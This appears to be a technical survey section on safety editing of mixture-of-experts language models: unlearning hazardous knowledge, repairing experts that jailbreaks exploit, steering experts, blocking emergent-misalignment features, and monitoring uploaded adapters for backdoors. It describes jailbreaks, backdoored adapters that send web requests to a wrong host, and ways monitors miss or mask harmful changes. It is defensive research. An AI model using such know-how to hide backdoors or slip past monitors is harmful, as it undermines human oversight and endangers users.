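| Weights of selected routed experts | The relevant tokens keep going to those experts | All other text that uses the same experts |
| Router | Other experts already produce the wanted behavior | Any text with similar hidden states |
| Attention | The behavior depends on what attention adds to the hidden state | Every token, and the choice of experts |
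| Direction or feature in the residual stream | The behavior depends on it, and the model can't easily use another one instead | Everything else that reads it, including later routers |

The condition for routed experts has no equivalent in a dense model. The edit itself can break this condition, because training an expert can also change which experts receive the tokens. The clearest evidence of this comes from unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest.

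### When tokens move away from the edited expert

Many unlearning methods minimize a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the prediction errors on the text to forget and on other text. In an MoE model, training can increase the first error by changing the experts that hold the knowledge, or by sending tokens to experts that don't hold it.

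In one experiment in *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Qwen1.5-MoE using gradient ascent, which only maximizes the error on the text to forget. They measured that knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%, and general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Trained parts | Hazardous knowledge | General ability |
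|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 59.8% |
| Experts and routers | 29.5% | 33.9% |
| Experts only | 25.4% | 32.4% |
| Routers only | 25.3% | 29.8% |

Training only the routers lowered the hazardous-knowledge score to chance, although the experts' weights did not change. General ability also fell close to chance, so the router training had partly broken the model. Even so, the result shows that a low score does not prove the experts have lost the knowledge.

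As unlearning went on, fewer of the originally selected experts processed the text the model was meant to forget. This happened even when Zhuang and colleagues froze the routers, because the hidden states still changed. Unlearning then updated other experts, which may never have held the knowledge. The team attributes the loss of general ability to these updates.

In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether the knowledge remained. When unlearning had changed a question's routing, they forced the model to use the original experts, much as in the routing replay described earlier. After ordinary unlearning, this raised accuracy on the hazardous questions from 26% to 37%, so some of the knowledge had survived. The changed routing was probably not the only thing hiding it, because adding five example questions to the prompt raised accuracy to 38% without any change to the router.

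### Keeping the edit and the tokens together

Zhuang and colleagues proposed unlearning by training only one expert and its router. From all the experts in all layers, they pick the one with the highest average gate weight on the text to forget. An extra penalty, $\lVert g-a\rVert^2$, keeps that expert in use, where $g$ is the router's output and $a$ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. Adding this to RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles hidden states on the text to forget, raised general ability after unlearning from 35.6% to 53.5%, with hazardous knowledge near chance in both cases.

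Choosing the right expert mattered much more for Qwen1.5-MoE than for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Training a random expert left hazardous knowledge at 35.1% in Qwen. In DeepSeek, a random expert left it at 27.2%, compared with 28.6% for the chosen expert. Shared experts were a poor target, because training DeepSeek's four shared experts along with the chosen expert cut general ability to 35.5%, compared with 51.0% for the chosen expert alone.

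When Zhu and colleagues forced the original routes after single-expert unlearning, accuracy rose from 25% to 33%. They conclude that other experts still held some of the knowledge. Their own method leaves all the experts trainable and restricts the router instead. Let $\Delta e_j$ be the change in the router's vector for expert $j$. For each hidden state $u$ from the text to retain, the ideal constraints are

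$$\Delta e_j\cdot u=0\quad\text{if the original router selected expert } j,$$

$$\Delta e_j\cdot u\le s_{\min}-s_j\quad\text{otherwise,}$$

where $s_j$ is the expert's original raw score and $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score among the selected experts. Selected experts keep their scores and the others can't overtake them, so the selection stays the same for those hidden states. Enforcing this on all the retained text would take too much computation, so they approximate it on each training batch.

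| Router during RMU unlearning | Hazardous knowledge | Retained ability | Routing similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 26% | 35% | 0.43 |
| Frozen | 26% | 32% | 0.57 |
| Restricted by GRIP | 24% | 65% | 0.96 |
| Unrestricted, then corrected once at the end | 28% | 66% | 0.99 |

Routing similarity is the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning, divided by the number selected at either time. Freezing the router preserved neither the routing nor the model's abilities. With GRIP's full restriction, forcing the original routes raised accuracy only from 24% to 27%. Training takes 1.71 times as long with this restriction and 1.21 times as long with the faster version, which uses a single correction. The forced-route result applies only to the full restriction, so the faster version would have to be tested separately.

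A selected expert can also have too little protection from the retained text. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, write expert $i$'s gradient as

$$\nabla_i\mathcal{L}=-p_i^{f}\,\bar g_i^{\,f}+\lambda\,p_i^{r}\,\bar g_i^{\,r}$$

where $p_i^f$ and $p_i^r$ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that go to the expert, and $\bar g_i^{\,f}$ and $\bar g_i^{\,r}$ are the average gradients from those tokens. Suppose an expert receives 30% of the forget tokens but only 2% of the retain tokens. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the average gradients are equally large, the push to forget is 15 times as strong as the push to retain. Raising $\lambda$ protects this expert more, but it also restrains experts that already had enough protection.

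The unlearning method TRACE trains only experts that the forget text activates unusually often. It also gives more weight to tokens from the retain data that pass through those experts. The table shows general ability after each method had reduced hazardous knowledge to between 25% and 31%.

| Unlearning method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.5% | 56.7% |
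| Forget and retain losses, no expert selection | 23.0% | 37.2% |
| SEUF's single expert | 49.2% | 45.5% |
| TRACE's selected experts, ordinary weighting | 57.3% | 53.4% |
| TRACE's selected experts, extra weight on retain tokens | 58.2% | 55.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the selection, and the extra weighting added only 1 to 2 points. The weighting mattered more on a different task, which was to remove Harry Potter book text from Qwen3-30B-A3B. There, it raised the score from 55.2 to 66.0 on related knowledge that the model was supposed to keep.

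Zhuang and colleagues found that training more experts did more damage. General ability was 51.0% after training one expert and 28.5% after training three in different layers. This seems to contradict TRACE's results. One likely reason is that their comparison used gradient ascent, which normally has no retain loss, so the added experts were unprotected too. A developer who edits several experts therefore needs retain examples that use those experts. Xie and colleagues found that retain text from the same subjects as the forget text shared more of its routes, and that ordinary unlearning with such text did about as well as TRACE with Wikipedia text.

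### Repairing experts and then the router

Liang and colleagues found a similar problem when trying to make MoE models refuse more reliably. After full fine-tuning on refusals, OLMoE gave harmless answers to 99–100% of jailbreak prompts (harmful requests reworded to get past a model's refusals). When they forced the model to use its original routing while reading the prompt, the share fell to 54–61%. They conclude that full fine-tuning had partly routed jailbreak prompts away from the experts responsible for unsafe answers, without repairing those experts.

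Their own method, Routing-Aware Safety Alignment (RASA), trains the experts and the router separately:

1. Pair each harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version of the same request that it answers. Discard pairs that don't fit this description, and check them again in every round.
2. Score each expert by how much more often the router selects it for the jailbreak versions:

$$\Delta_i=P(\text{selected}\mid\text{jailbreak})-P(\text{selected}\mid\text{refused})$$

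3. Select the experts with the highest scores, about 10% to 15% of the total. Freeze the router and everything else, and train these experts to answer the jailbreak versions with varied refusals.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat both versions alike. The loss is the KL divergence from its average probabilities on the refused requests to those on the jailbreak versions, averaged over layers.
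5. Repeat for three rounds, with equal numbers of passes over the data for the experts and the router.

These "safety-critical experts" are therefore experts that successful jailbreaks use more, whereas *SAFEx* used the term for experts that help a model refuse.

The table shows results for OLMoE trained on DeepInception, a jailbreak that wraps a request in layers of fiction. This training did not include FlipAttack, which scrambles the text. Over-refusal is the share of safe but alarming-sounding requests that the model refuses.

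| Trained parts | Harmless, DeepInception | Harmless, FlipAttack | TruthfulQA | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 47% | 73% | 17% |
| Selected experts and router, in turn (RASA) | 100% | 38% | 73% | 12% |
| Selected experts only | 90% | 46% | 73% | 14% |
| Router only | 8% | 22% | 74% | 10% |
| Random experts in place of selected ones | 100% | 99% | 42% | 84% |
| All weights | 100% | 100% | 17% | 100% |

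Training the router alone didn't help, presumably because no other group of experts already handled these prompts safely. Training the selected experts alone achieved most of the repair. When OLMoE was trained on each jailbreak separately, the router step added 10 points on DeepInception, 12 on a third jailbreak and nothing on FlipAttack. Liang and colleagues also argue that the router step limits over-refusal, but the support for this is uneven. Skipping the step raised over-refusal by 12 points in one of OLMoE's three runs, by 2 points in another and not at all in the third.

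Training randomly chosen experts instead of the ones RASA selects taught the model to refuse the training attack just as well. The refusals also generalized much better to FlipAttack, but the model then refused 84% of safe requests. Across both models and all three jailbreaks, over-refusal was 22 to 72 points higher with random experts than with RASA. So other experts can also learn to refuse, and RASA's selection mainly makes the refusals narrower.

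Liang and colleagues attribute the random experts' success to changed routing, but they report the routing test only for full fine-tuning and RASA. Layer depth could also explain their success. Across all batches, RASA selected between 234 and 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, and 86% to 96% of those were in the first four layers. Those layers have only 256 experts, so RASA trained at least 79% of them at some point. RASA therefore selected for early layers more than for particular experts, while random experts would mostly have come from later layers. A fair comparison would draw the random experts from the same layers as RASA's.

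Wang and colleagues found that early layers in GPT-OSS-20B respond more to individual tokens than to context. If the same is true of OLMoE, RASA may have taught it to refuse text with the unusual wording of one jailbreak, which would explain why training on DeepInception didn't help against FlipAttack. Training on all three jailbreaks together fixed this, and 98% to 100% of answers to each were harmless. Over-refusal rose to 24%, from 17% in the original OLMoE and 5% in the original Qwen3-30B-A3B.

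The same team also swapped expert weights between the original and repaired OLMoE models. Restoring the selected experts' original weights in the repaired model lowered the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%. Putting only the repaired experts into the original model raised it from 10% to 74%. If the swapped set included every expert that RASA trained, the expert updates contributed 64 to 69 points and the router updates 21 to 26. This is good evidence that most of the repair is in the expert weights.

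The random control for this swap is weaker. Restoring an equal number of random experts left 92% of answers harmless, but RASA had not trained most of those experts, so restoring them changed nothing.

The repaired model also passed the routing test, with 94% to 96% of its answers to jailbreak prompts still harmless when the original routes were forced. However, RASA had changed the routing much less than full fine-tuning had, so restoring the original routes disturbed the model less. Forcing equally large random routing changes on both models would show how much of the difference between them comes from the size of the change.

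RASA works less well when an attack takes several turns. On a fixed set of human-written multi-turn attacks, a version trained on similar conversations raised the share of harmless answers from 18% to 68% in OLMoE and from 6% to 76% in Qwen3. Against automated attackers that adapted to the model's replies, 20% of OLMoE's answers were harmless with the standard version, and 45% to 55% were harmless with a version trained on whole conversations.

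### Switching experts on and off

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the router's scores whenever the model runs. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, call their version SteerMoE. To find experts linked to safety, they pair each harmful request with a refusal and with a harmful answer. They then compare how often the router selects each expert on the tokens of the two responses:

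$$\Delta_i=\frac{A_i^{\mathrm{safe}}}{N^{\mathrm{safe}}}-\frac{A_i^{\mathrm{unsafe}}}{N^{\mathrm{unsafe}}}$$

$A_i$ is the number of response tokens that used expert $i$, and $N$ is the total number of response tokens. For each token the model then processes, SteerMoE converts the router's raw scores to log probabilities $s_i$. It raises experts with the most positive differences just above the highest score, and lowers those with the most negative differences just below the lowest:

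$$s_i\leftarrow\max_j s_j+\epsilon\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_i\leftarrow\min_j s_j-\epsilon$$

The small margin $\epsilon$ (0.01, for example) puts a promoted expert at the top without removing the other selected experts from the mixture.

This works only if some experts already support the wanted behavior. The gains varied by model and type of request. Qwen3-30B-A3B's share of safe answers rose from 7% to 27% on requests wrapped in a role-play jailbreak, but it had little room to improve on plain harmful requests, where it was already at 98% to 100%. Mixtral's share rose from 66% to 80% on one set of plain harmful requests, but only from 12% to 17% with the role-play jailbreak. All the models still complied with all 100 harmless requests in a test of over-refusal, and their fluency hardly changed.

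Liang and colleagues tested SteerMoE on the jailbreaks they had used for RASA, and it raised the share of harmless answers by only 2 to 4 points. SafeMoE's routing penalty also made little difference on these jailbreaks, but it is meant to preserve refusal during fine-tuning, not to resist them.

SteerMoE also made models more faithful to documents in the prompt. To find the relevant experts, Fayyaz and colleagues compared routing on the same question with and without a passage containing the answer. The largest gain was 27 points. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 28% to 45% at noticing contradictions between documents, and from 81% to 97% at answering from a passage with altered facts. Its accuracy on a control test of ordinary reading comprehension stayed at 95%. OLMoE improved on some tests but fell from 97% to 94% on the one with altered facts.

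As with any routing preference, a high score may reflect only wording, such as the phrase "I'm sorry" in refusals. The intervention is also broad because it promotes the same experts on every token. But it needs no training and is easy to undo, so a developer can use it to check a shortlist of experts before training any of them.

### Blocking features instead of experts

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, prevented emergent misalignment by restricting features in the residual stream during fine-tuning. They worked with dense models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They first fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice to produce a misaligned version. They then used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 to get a list of features to compare between the original and misaligned models.

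They looked for features that had changed a lot and that could both cause and reduce misalignment. Adding such a feature's direction to the original model's hidden state had to produce misaligned answers, and subtracting it in the misaligned model had to reduce them. They ranked the features by how strong these effects could get before too many answers became incoherent, and kept 20. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty:

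$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{block}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,z'_k-z_k)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,z_k-z'_k)^2\right]$$

Here $z_k$ and $z'_k$ are feature $k$'s activations in the original model and the one being trained. $K^+$ contains the features whose activations rose in the misaligned version, and $K^-$ contains those whose activations fell. The penalty is zero unless a feature's activation moves in the harmful direction.

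The fine-tuning task was to give bad advice or write insecure code, so success meant learning to do that without misbehaving elsewhere. Across six subjects, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and task performance fell by a relative 4.1%. The same 20 features, found using financial advice alone, worked for all six subjects. Blocking random features did not reduce misalignment.

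These results came from one pass over the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They tested several explanations:

- Later layers might have learned to work around the restricted features. But misalignment still returned when they froze every layer after layer 20.
- The problem might already be present at layer 20. Replacing that layer's hidden states with the original model's, at each generated token, eliminated the misalignment.
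- The model might be using other features at layer 20. A new search found more features there that could steer misalignment, and blocking them together with the original 20 kept it lower during long training.

Training most likely used other directions with a similar effect. This resembles the unlearning failures, except that training avoided blocked features instead of edited experts.

Because this penalty acts on the residual stream, a developer could use it in an MoE model without knowing which expert or other part of the model produced the feature. That would be useful for emergent misalignment, whose location in MoE models is still unknown. But training could also lower the penalty by sending tokens to different experts, so the developer would need to check the routing here too.

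A direction can also come from a single expert's output. To estimate such directions for refusal, Marbut and colleagues had to make every expert process every token, because rarely selected experts would otherwise have produced too few outputs for a reliable average. Estimating a direction from the combined residual stream avoids this problem.

### A procedure for making an edit

1. Run the swap test in both directions on attention, shared experts and routed experts. Test smaller groups of experts only if the routed experts matter, and draw the random controls from trained experts in the same layers. If the fine-tune changed only attention, use routing replay instead.

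2. Edit the smallest part that passes. A part passes if changing it removes most of the bad behavior, if matched random parts don't have the same effect, and if the answers stay coherent. "Smallest" should refer to how much text the edit affects, not to the number of weights. If reverting the part keeps the task accuracy, no further training is necessary. Otherwise, train that part on the wanted behavior and include ordinary examples that use the same experts.

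3. Recheck the routing on harmful and ordinary requests, including the generated tokens. Then force the original routes in the edited model. If the bad behavior or the removed knowledge comes back, the edit depends on sending tokens elsewhere. Use equally large random changes in routing as a control. Freezing the router doesn't make this step unnecessary.

4. Test unrelated abilities, over-refusal and paraphrased prompts. The paraphrases should include styles that the training data didn't contain, prompts with worked examples, and conversations of several turns. RASA's DeepInception run would have looked perfect on that jailbreak alone, and the random-expert run would have looked even better without the over-refusal test. If an edit fails in either way, change the training examples before adding more experts.

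5. Fine-tune the edited model again on benign data, and do the same to the unedited model for comparison. Use the kinds of adapters and datasets that later users are likely to choose, with several seeds, and repeat steps 3 and 4 at several points during training. A single short run isn't enough, because BLOCK-EM looked successful after one pass and then failed with more training. If the repair fades, try a broader edit or repeat the repair after every fine-tune, and run the safety tests again before each release.

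## Monitoring adapters for mixture-of-experts models

Companies that host models often run adapters that their customers trained, and developers download adapters from public repositories. They usually have the adapter's weights and a short description of its purpose, but not its training data. A sensible order of checks for a new adapter is:

1. List the modules that it changes.
2. Inspect its weight updates, separately for attention, the router, shared experts and routed experts.
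3. Run the base and adapted models on a fixed set of probe prompts and compare their routing.
4. Compare their outputs on the same prompts.
5. If any check raises an alarm, run component swaps to find the part responsible.

The first four checks take little computation, so a recipient can run them on every adapter. Each check covers only some kinds of change, so an adapter that passes one should still go through the next.

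### Listing the changed modules

The list determines which later checks can work. A detector built for attention updates is useless on an adapter that changes only experts, and comparing router weights is useless if the router was frozen.

An expert adapter may not contain any LoRA matrices, in which case a program that looks only for them would find nothing to inspect. *ExpertWeave* (Shi, Sadri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for running several ESFT adapters on one base model. Each adapter holds complete replacement weights for its selected experts. In ten such adapters for a model with 16 billion weights, the average number of replaced experts per layer ranged from 3.9 to 9.5, and no layer had more than 13. To get the update for each replaced expert, the recipient has to subtract the base expert's weights from the replacement weights.

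With ESFT, the list of experts is also a clue to the training data, because the method selects the experts that the router uses most on that data. If the adapter is described as a math adapter, the recipient can run math text through the base model and check whether the router uses roughly the same experts. A clear mismatch would justify a closer look, but a match would be weak evidence that the description is accurate, since different datasets can use the same experts.

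### Inspecting the weights

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests rarely find one because the tester doesn't know the trigger, so researchers have looked for signs of backdoors in the weights.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five statistics for the update to each of the four attention projections in one layer. Most of them use the update's singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions:

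- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$
- the total size of the update (its Frobenius norm)
- the concentration, $\sigma_1/\sum_j\sigma_j$
- the entropy, $-\sum_j\pi_j\log\pi_j$ with $\pi_j=\sigma_j/\sum_i\sigma_i$, which is high when the directions are about equally strong
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

For example, an update with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.8, and one with 4, 3 and 3 has a concentration of 0.4. The team expected backdoors to produce concentrated updates because a backdoor is often a simple link between a trigger and a response.

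For each of three dense models with 2 to 3 billion weights, a simple linear classifier trained on 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters correctly labeled all 50 benign and all 50 backdoored test adapters. The size of the update was the weakest clue, and the strongest clue differed between models.

The classifier raised no false alarms on 50 benign adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. Those adapters also came from four of the eight datasets used for calibration, so the result doesn't show how often the classifier would flag an adapter for an unfamiliar but harmless task.

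*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tried to recognize the training objective instead. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B that changed only the query and value projections. Ten came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 14 from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Paul reversed the preferences, so the DPO models learned to favor either harmful or unhelpful answers.

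A classifier based on the updates' size, shape and direction separated ordinary adapters from the rest with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance with the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. Average compliance was 26.6% for adapters trained to favor harmful answers and 11.2% for ordinary ones.

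This correlation mostly reflects the gap between ordinary adapters, which scored near 0.001, and DPO adapters, which scored near 0.999. The groups also differed in training method, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize DPO. Distinguishing between the two DPO objectives avoids that problem. The AUC for that task was again 1.00, but the test set had only five adapters.

Paul also built adapters from differences in activations, without training. The classifier scored all of them as healthier than every DPO adapter. The untrained adapters produced incoherent text, so they poorly represent other kinds of harmful training. Still, the result supports Paul's advice to calibrate separately for each training method.

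Paul's type of spectral features did much worse in a later comparison. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tested them on four dense models with 7 to 8 billion weights and got AUCs of 0.63 to 0.68. Their own method measures how similar two adapters $i$ and $j$ are across all the inspected matrices $m$:

$$K(i,j)=\sum_m\langle\Delta W_{i,m},\Delta W_{j,m}\rangle$$

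The inner product multiplies matching entries of the two updates and adds up the results. The team averaged a set of harmful reference adapters into one update, $\mu_C$, and a set of refusal and benign references into another, $\mu_N$. They then looked for the non-negative weights that best reproduce the unknown update:

$$\Delta W\approx\gamma_C\,\mu_C+\gamma_N\,\mu_N,\qquad s_H=\frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

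A high $s_H$ means that the adapter resembles the harmful references more than it resembles the other references. AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 in four settings. In one of these, the harmful and safe adapters were trained on the same prompts and differed only in whether the target answers complied or refused. Four to eight references of each kind worked almost as well as 16.

The method depends on having references for the kind of harm it is meant to detect. Without backdoored references, its AUC on backdoored adapters was 0.23, worse than chance. Adding them raised the AUC to only 0.72.

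In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed Gemma 3 270M's weights, along with a description of what the fine-tune was for. Some of the fine-tunes had a backdoor that made Gemma write code that sent web requests to the wrong host. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters.

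The summary was a poor fit for these adapters. One of its two tables lists the words that the last layer's feed-forward block now favors, and it was empty because the adapters changed only attention. The other table lists words linked to the strongest directions of each update, and it included the wrong host's ending for only 7 of the 48 adapters.

### Why these results may not apply to experts

These experiments all used dense models, so they don't show that a detector is reliable on an MoE model. The detectors would also measure little of what changes when an adapter modifies only experts.

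| Detector | What it uses | On an expert-only adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Attention updates in one layer | Nothing to measure |
| Paul | Query and value updates | Nothing to measure |
| Bao and colleagues | Query and value updates, compared with references | No overlap with the references |
| Bulut's weight summary | Updates to matrices that write to the residual stream, and the last feed-forward block | Partial coverage, untested |

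If an adapter shares no modules with the references, software may still return a score that looks benign. Both weights in Bao and colleagues' formula are then zero, and their implementation adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, so the score is 0. The recipient should use the module list to identify such an adapter and record it as "not covered".

Extending the detectors to expert matrices would take more than adding those matrices to the input. With a nominal rank of 64 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rule in Hugging Face's example gives each expert a rank-1 adapter. A rank-1 update has only one nonzero singular value, so its concentration is always 1 and its entropy is always 0. Its two measures of size are also identical, which leaves only size and kurtosis to distinguish one update from another.

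Normal values would also vary among experts. Even in a harmless adapter, an expert that trained on 200,000 tokens will probably have a larger and differently shaped update than one that trained on 1,000. Detectors would have to account for how many tokens each expert trained on, or they might flag some experts just for training on more.

Bulut's table for the last feed-forward block has another problem. The script feeds the block one token embedding at a time, without surrounding text. In an MoE model, the router might send these artificial inputs to different experts than it uses for real text.

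### False alarms from thousands of matrices

Adapting every expert matrix in Qwen3-30B-A3B produces 3 × 128 × 48 = 18,432 updates, compared with 4 × 48 = 192 for attention. Suppose a detector tests each matrix separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It will then raise an average of about 0.2 false alarms on a clean attention adapter and about 18 on a clean expert adapter. If the errors are independent, it will flag at least one matrix in about 17% of clean attention adapters and in nearly all clean expert adapters.

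A stricter threshold reduces alarms but is hard to set. To raise alarms on only 0.1% of clean expert adapters, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one matrix in 18 million. Measuring such a low rate would take many millions of clean matrices. The 18,432 matrices in one adapter don't count as that many independent examples, because they come from the same training run.

Bao and colleagues instead pool the matrices into one score before applying a threshold. Suppose each clean matrix has a score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pooled score is the sum divided by $\sqrt{18{,}432}\approx136$. If harmful training raises every matrix's score by 0.05, no single matrix stands out, but the pooled score rises by 6.8 standard deviations. If it raises one matrix's score by 8, the pooled score rises by only 0.06. That matrix could be found by checking the largest single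 score, since the highest of 18,432 clean scores is usually around 4.

A monitor therefore needs both a pooled score and a largest score. Computing both separately for attention, the router, shared experts and routed experts gives at most eight numbers per adapter, few enough to calibrate. It also keeps the many expert matrices from masking a change in attention.

The number of directions also matters for monitors that run alongside the model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the 20 strongest directions of the update to each layer's attention output matrix and feed-forward output matrix. The monitor records the normal range of each token's cosine similarity to every direction, and flags text if any similarity falls outside its range. On dense models, this caught 93% to 100% of completions with a backdoor trigger, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary text.

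After $n-1$ ordinary samples, the next one falls outside their range along a given direction only if it is the largest or smallest of all $n$, which has a probability of about $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A dense model with 48 layers would have 1,920 directions and need 384,000 samples to lower this bound to 1%.

Monitoring every expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B the same way would take up to 123,840 directions and nearly 25 million samples. The real rate could be far below the bound, because text that is unusual in one direction is often unusual in others. Rank-1 expert adapters would reduce the number of directions, since each adapter has only one.

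### Comparing routing on probe prompts

Routing is a signal that dense models don't have. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) defines a prompt's routing signature as a list of its expert utilization in every layer, scaled to sum to one within each layer. For a model with 16 layers of 64 experts, the signature has 1,024 numbers.

Wang, Li and Li measured how much text is needed for a stable profile of expert utilization. They fine-tuned four MoE models and compared each model's profile on small random samples with its profile on a much larger sample. On coding instructions, OLMoE, PhiMoE and TinyMistral needed fewer than 100 examples, while Mixtral needed about 1,000. Wang, Li and Li attribute the difference to model size, but PhiMoE has 42 billion weights and Mixtral has 47 billion, so total size probably doesn't explain it.

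Profiles on clinical guidelines varied more, even though each guideline was about 33 times as long as a coding sample. A varied dataset apparently needs more documents, even when the documents are long. With more than 1,000 samples, the correlation with the large sample was at least 0.98 for every model and dataset.

Running the base and adapted models on the same text removes much of the sampling noise from the comparison, because an unusual selection of prompts affects both models. The probe set still needs to be large enough to cover rarely used experts. A hundred coding samples contain about 8,900 tokens, so an expert that receives 0.1% of them processes only about nine.

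A stable profile can also be ambiguous. Wang, Li and Li found that a model fine-tuned on one code dataset had closely matching profiles on that dataset and on other code from GitHub. In OLMoE, even scientific papers and GitHub code shared some of their most-used experts, perhaps because both are highly structured. A profile might therefore suggest that someone trained an adapter on code, but it probably wouldn't show whether that code was secure.

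The amount of routing drift alone doesn't show whether an adapter is harmful, because benign fine-tuning also causes drift and attention adapters cause more of it than expert adapters. The recipient should compare the adapter with benign adapters that have the same placement. The probe set should include matched harmful and harmless requests, so the recipient can see whether routing changed unusually on the harmful ones.

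### Changes in the router's weights and scores

If an adapter changes the router, the recipient can measure the change for each expert. Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, use the change in the length of the expert's router vector:

$$\big|\,\lVert e'_i\rVert-\lVert e_i\rVert\,\big|$$

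To find experts that developers can remove, researchers trained a small adapter on Mixtral's router. They then discarded the adapter and removed the half of the experts whose router vectors had changed least in length. The remaining model scored 27.5% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 44.8% for the full model and about 16% for a model with experts removed at random. Changes in the router therefore roughly indicate which experts a task needs, but not whether the task is harmful.

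For monitoring, $\lVert e'_i-e_i\rVert$ is a safer measure than the change in length, because a vector can turn without getting longer or shorter. For example, changing $(3,4)$ to $(5,0)$ leaves the length at 5 but could change the expert's scores a great deal.

Both measures are zero when the router is frozen, even if the routing has changed. For such adapters, Janati and colleagues compare the raw scores $r_{i,t}$ on $N$ tokens of held-out text:

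$$\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(r'_{i,t}-r_{i,t}\right)^2}$$

For each token, a monitor should first subtract the average score change across experts from each expert's score change, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect routing.

A small change in the router doesn't show that the whole adapter had a small effect. When Janati and colleagues trained adapters on all the linear layers instead of just the router, the router changes became a worse guide to which experts to keep, and the pruned model scored 24.4%. They suggest that training could then improve the model by changing what the experts compute, with less need to change which experts the model used.

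### Comparing outputs

Comparing outputs worked much better than inspecting weights on Bulut's LoRA adapters. The base and adapted models each processed six example tasks with their reference answers, for twelve forward passes in total. At each position, a script recorded the tokens whose probability had at least doubled. It kept changes that occurred at the same word in at least three tasks, then compared them with the changes in clean fine-tunes.

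When the reviewing model read this list instead of the weight summary, it flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and 1 of the 48 clean ones. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the comparison could still work because training had made the wrong host somewhat more likely even without it. A simple threshold, without a language model reviewing the list, flagged 25 backdoored adapters and no clean ones.

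Output comparison doesn't depend on which modules changed, so a recipient could use it unchanged on an MoE model. It still needs testing there, since Bulut's adapters were all for one small dense model. The example tasks were also web requests, the kind of task the backdoor affected, so a backdoor in another kind of task might not have shown up.

The probe prompts should therefore cover more than the adapter's stated purpose. Harmful requests can reveal a loss of refusal, and open-ended questions can reveal emergent misalignment. The recipient should have both models write full answers to these prompts and score the answers, because a few changed token probabilities may not show whether an answer is harmful. Misalignment can peak partway through training, so every checkpoint that someone might use needs its own comparison.

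### Calibrating on benign adapters

A simple way to set thresholds for these checks is to run them all on $n$ benign adapters and use the highest value of each final score as its threshold. If a new benign adapter comes from the same population, its chance of exceeding a given threshold is at most $1/(n+1)$. This is about 2% with 50 benign adapters and 0.25% with 400, and reaching 0.1% takes 999. This bound holds however many matrices go into the score, even if they aren't independent. Using several scores still adds false alarms, so the recipient should either combine the scores before setting a threshold or divide the allowed false-alarm rate among them.

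Training 999 adapters for a large MoE model would take a lot of compute. Bao and colleagues needed four to eight references to compute a score, but that is far too few to set such a threshold. An AUC near 1 doesn't provide a threshold either, because it measures only whether bad adapters score higher than good ones.

To count as "the same population", the benign adapters should match the new one in base model, placement, rank and training method, and cover a similar range of tasks. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) tested a method for detecting models whose refusal behavior someone had removed. A calibrated threshold wrongly flagged 11% of benign checkpoints from model families left out of the calibration. A threshold in one of Bulut's scripts flagged no clean fine-tunes of the 270-million-weight model during development, but it flagged 17 of 27 clean fine-tunes of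 a 1-billion-weight model.

Benign adapters can also contain unusual-looking updates. In Bulut's weight summaries, the most unusual entry for each clean reference fine-tune scored between 5.8 and 14.2. The entry that exposed one of the backdoors scored 9.9, so its score alone would not have distinguished it from those entries. The reviewing model could recognize it because the entry showed the ending of one host name replacing another, which the fine-tune's description didn't allow.

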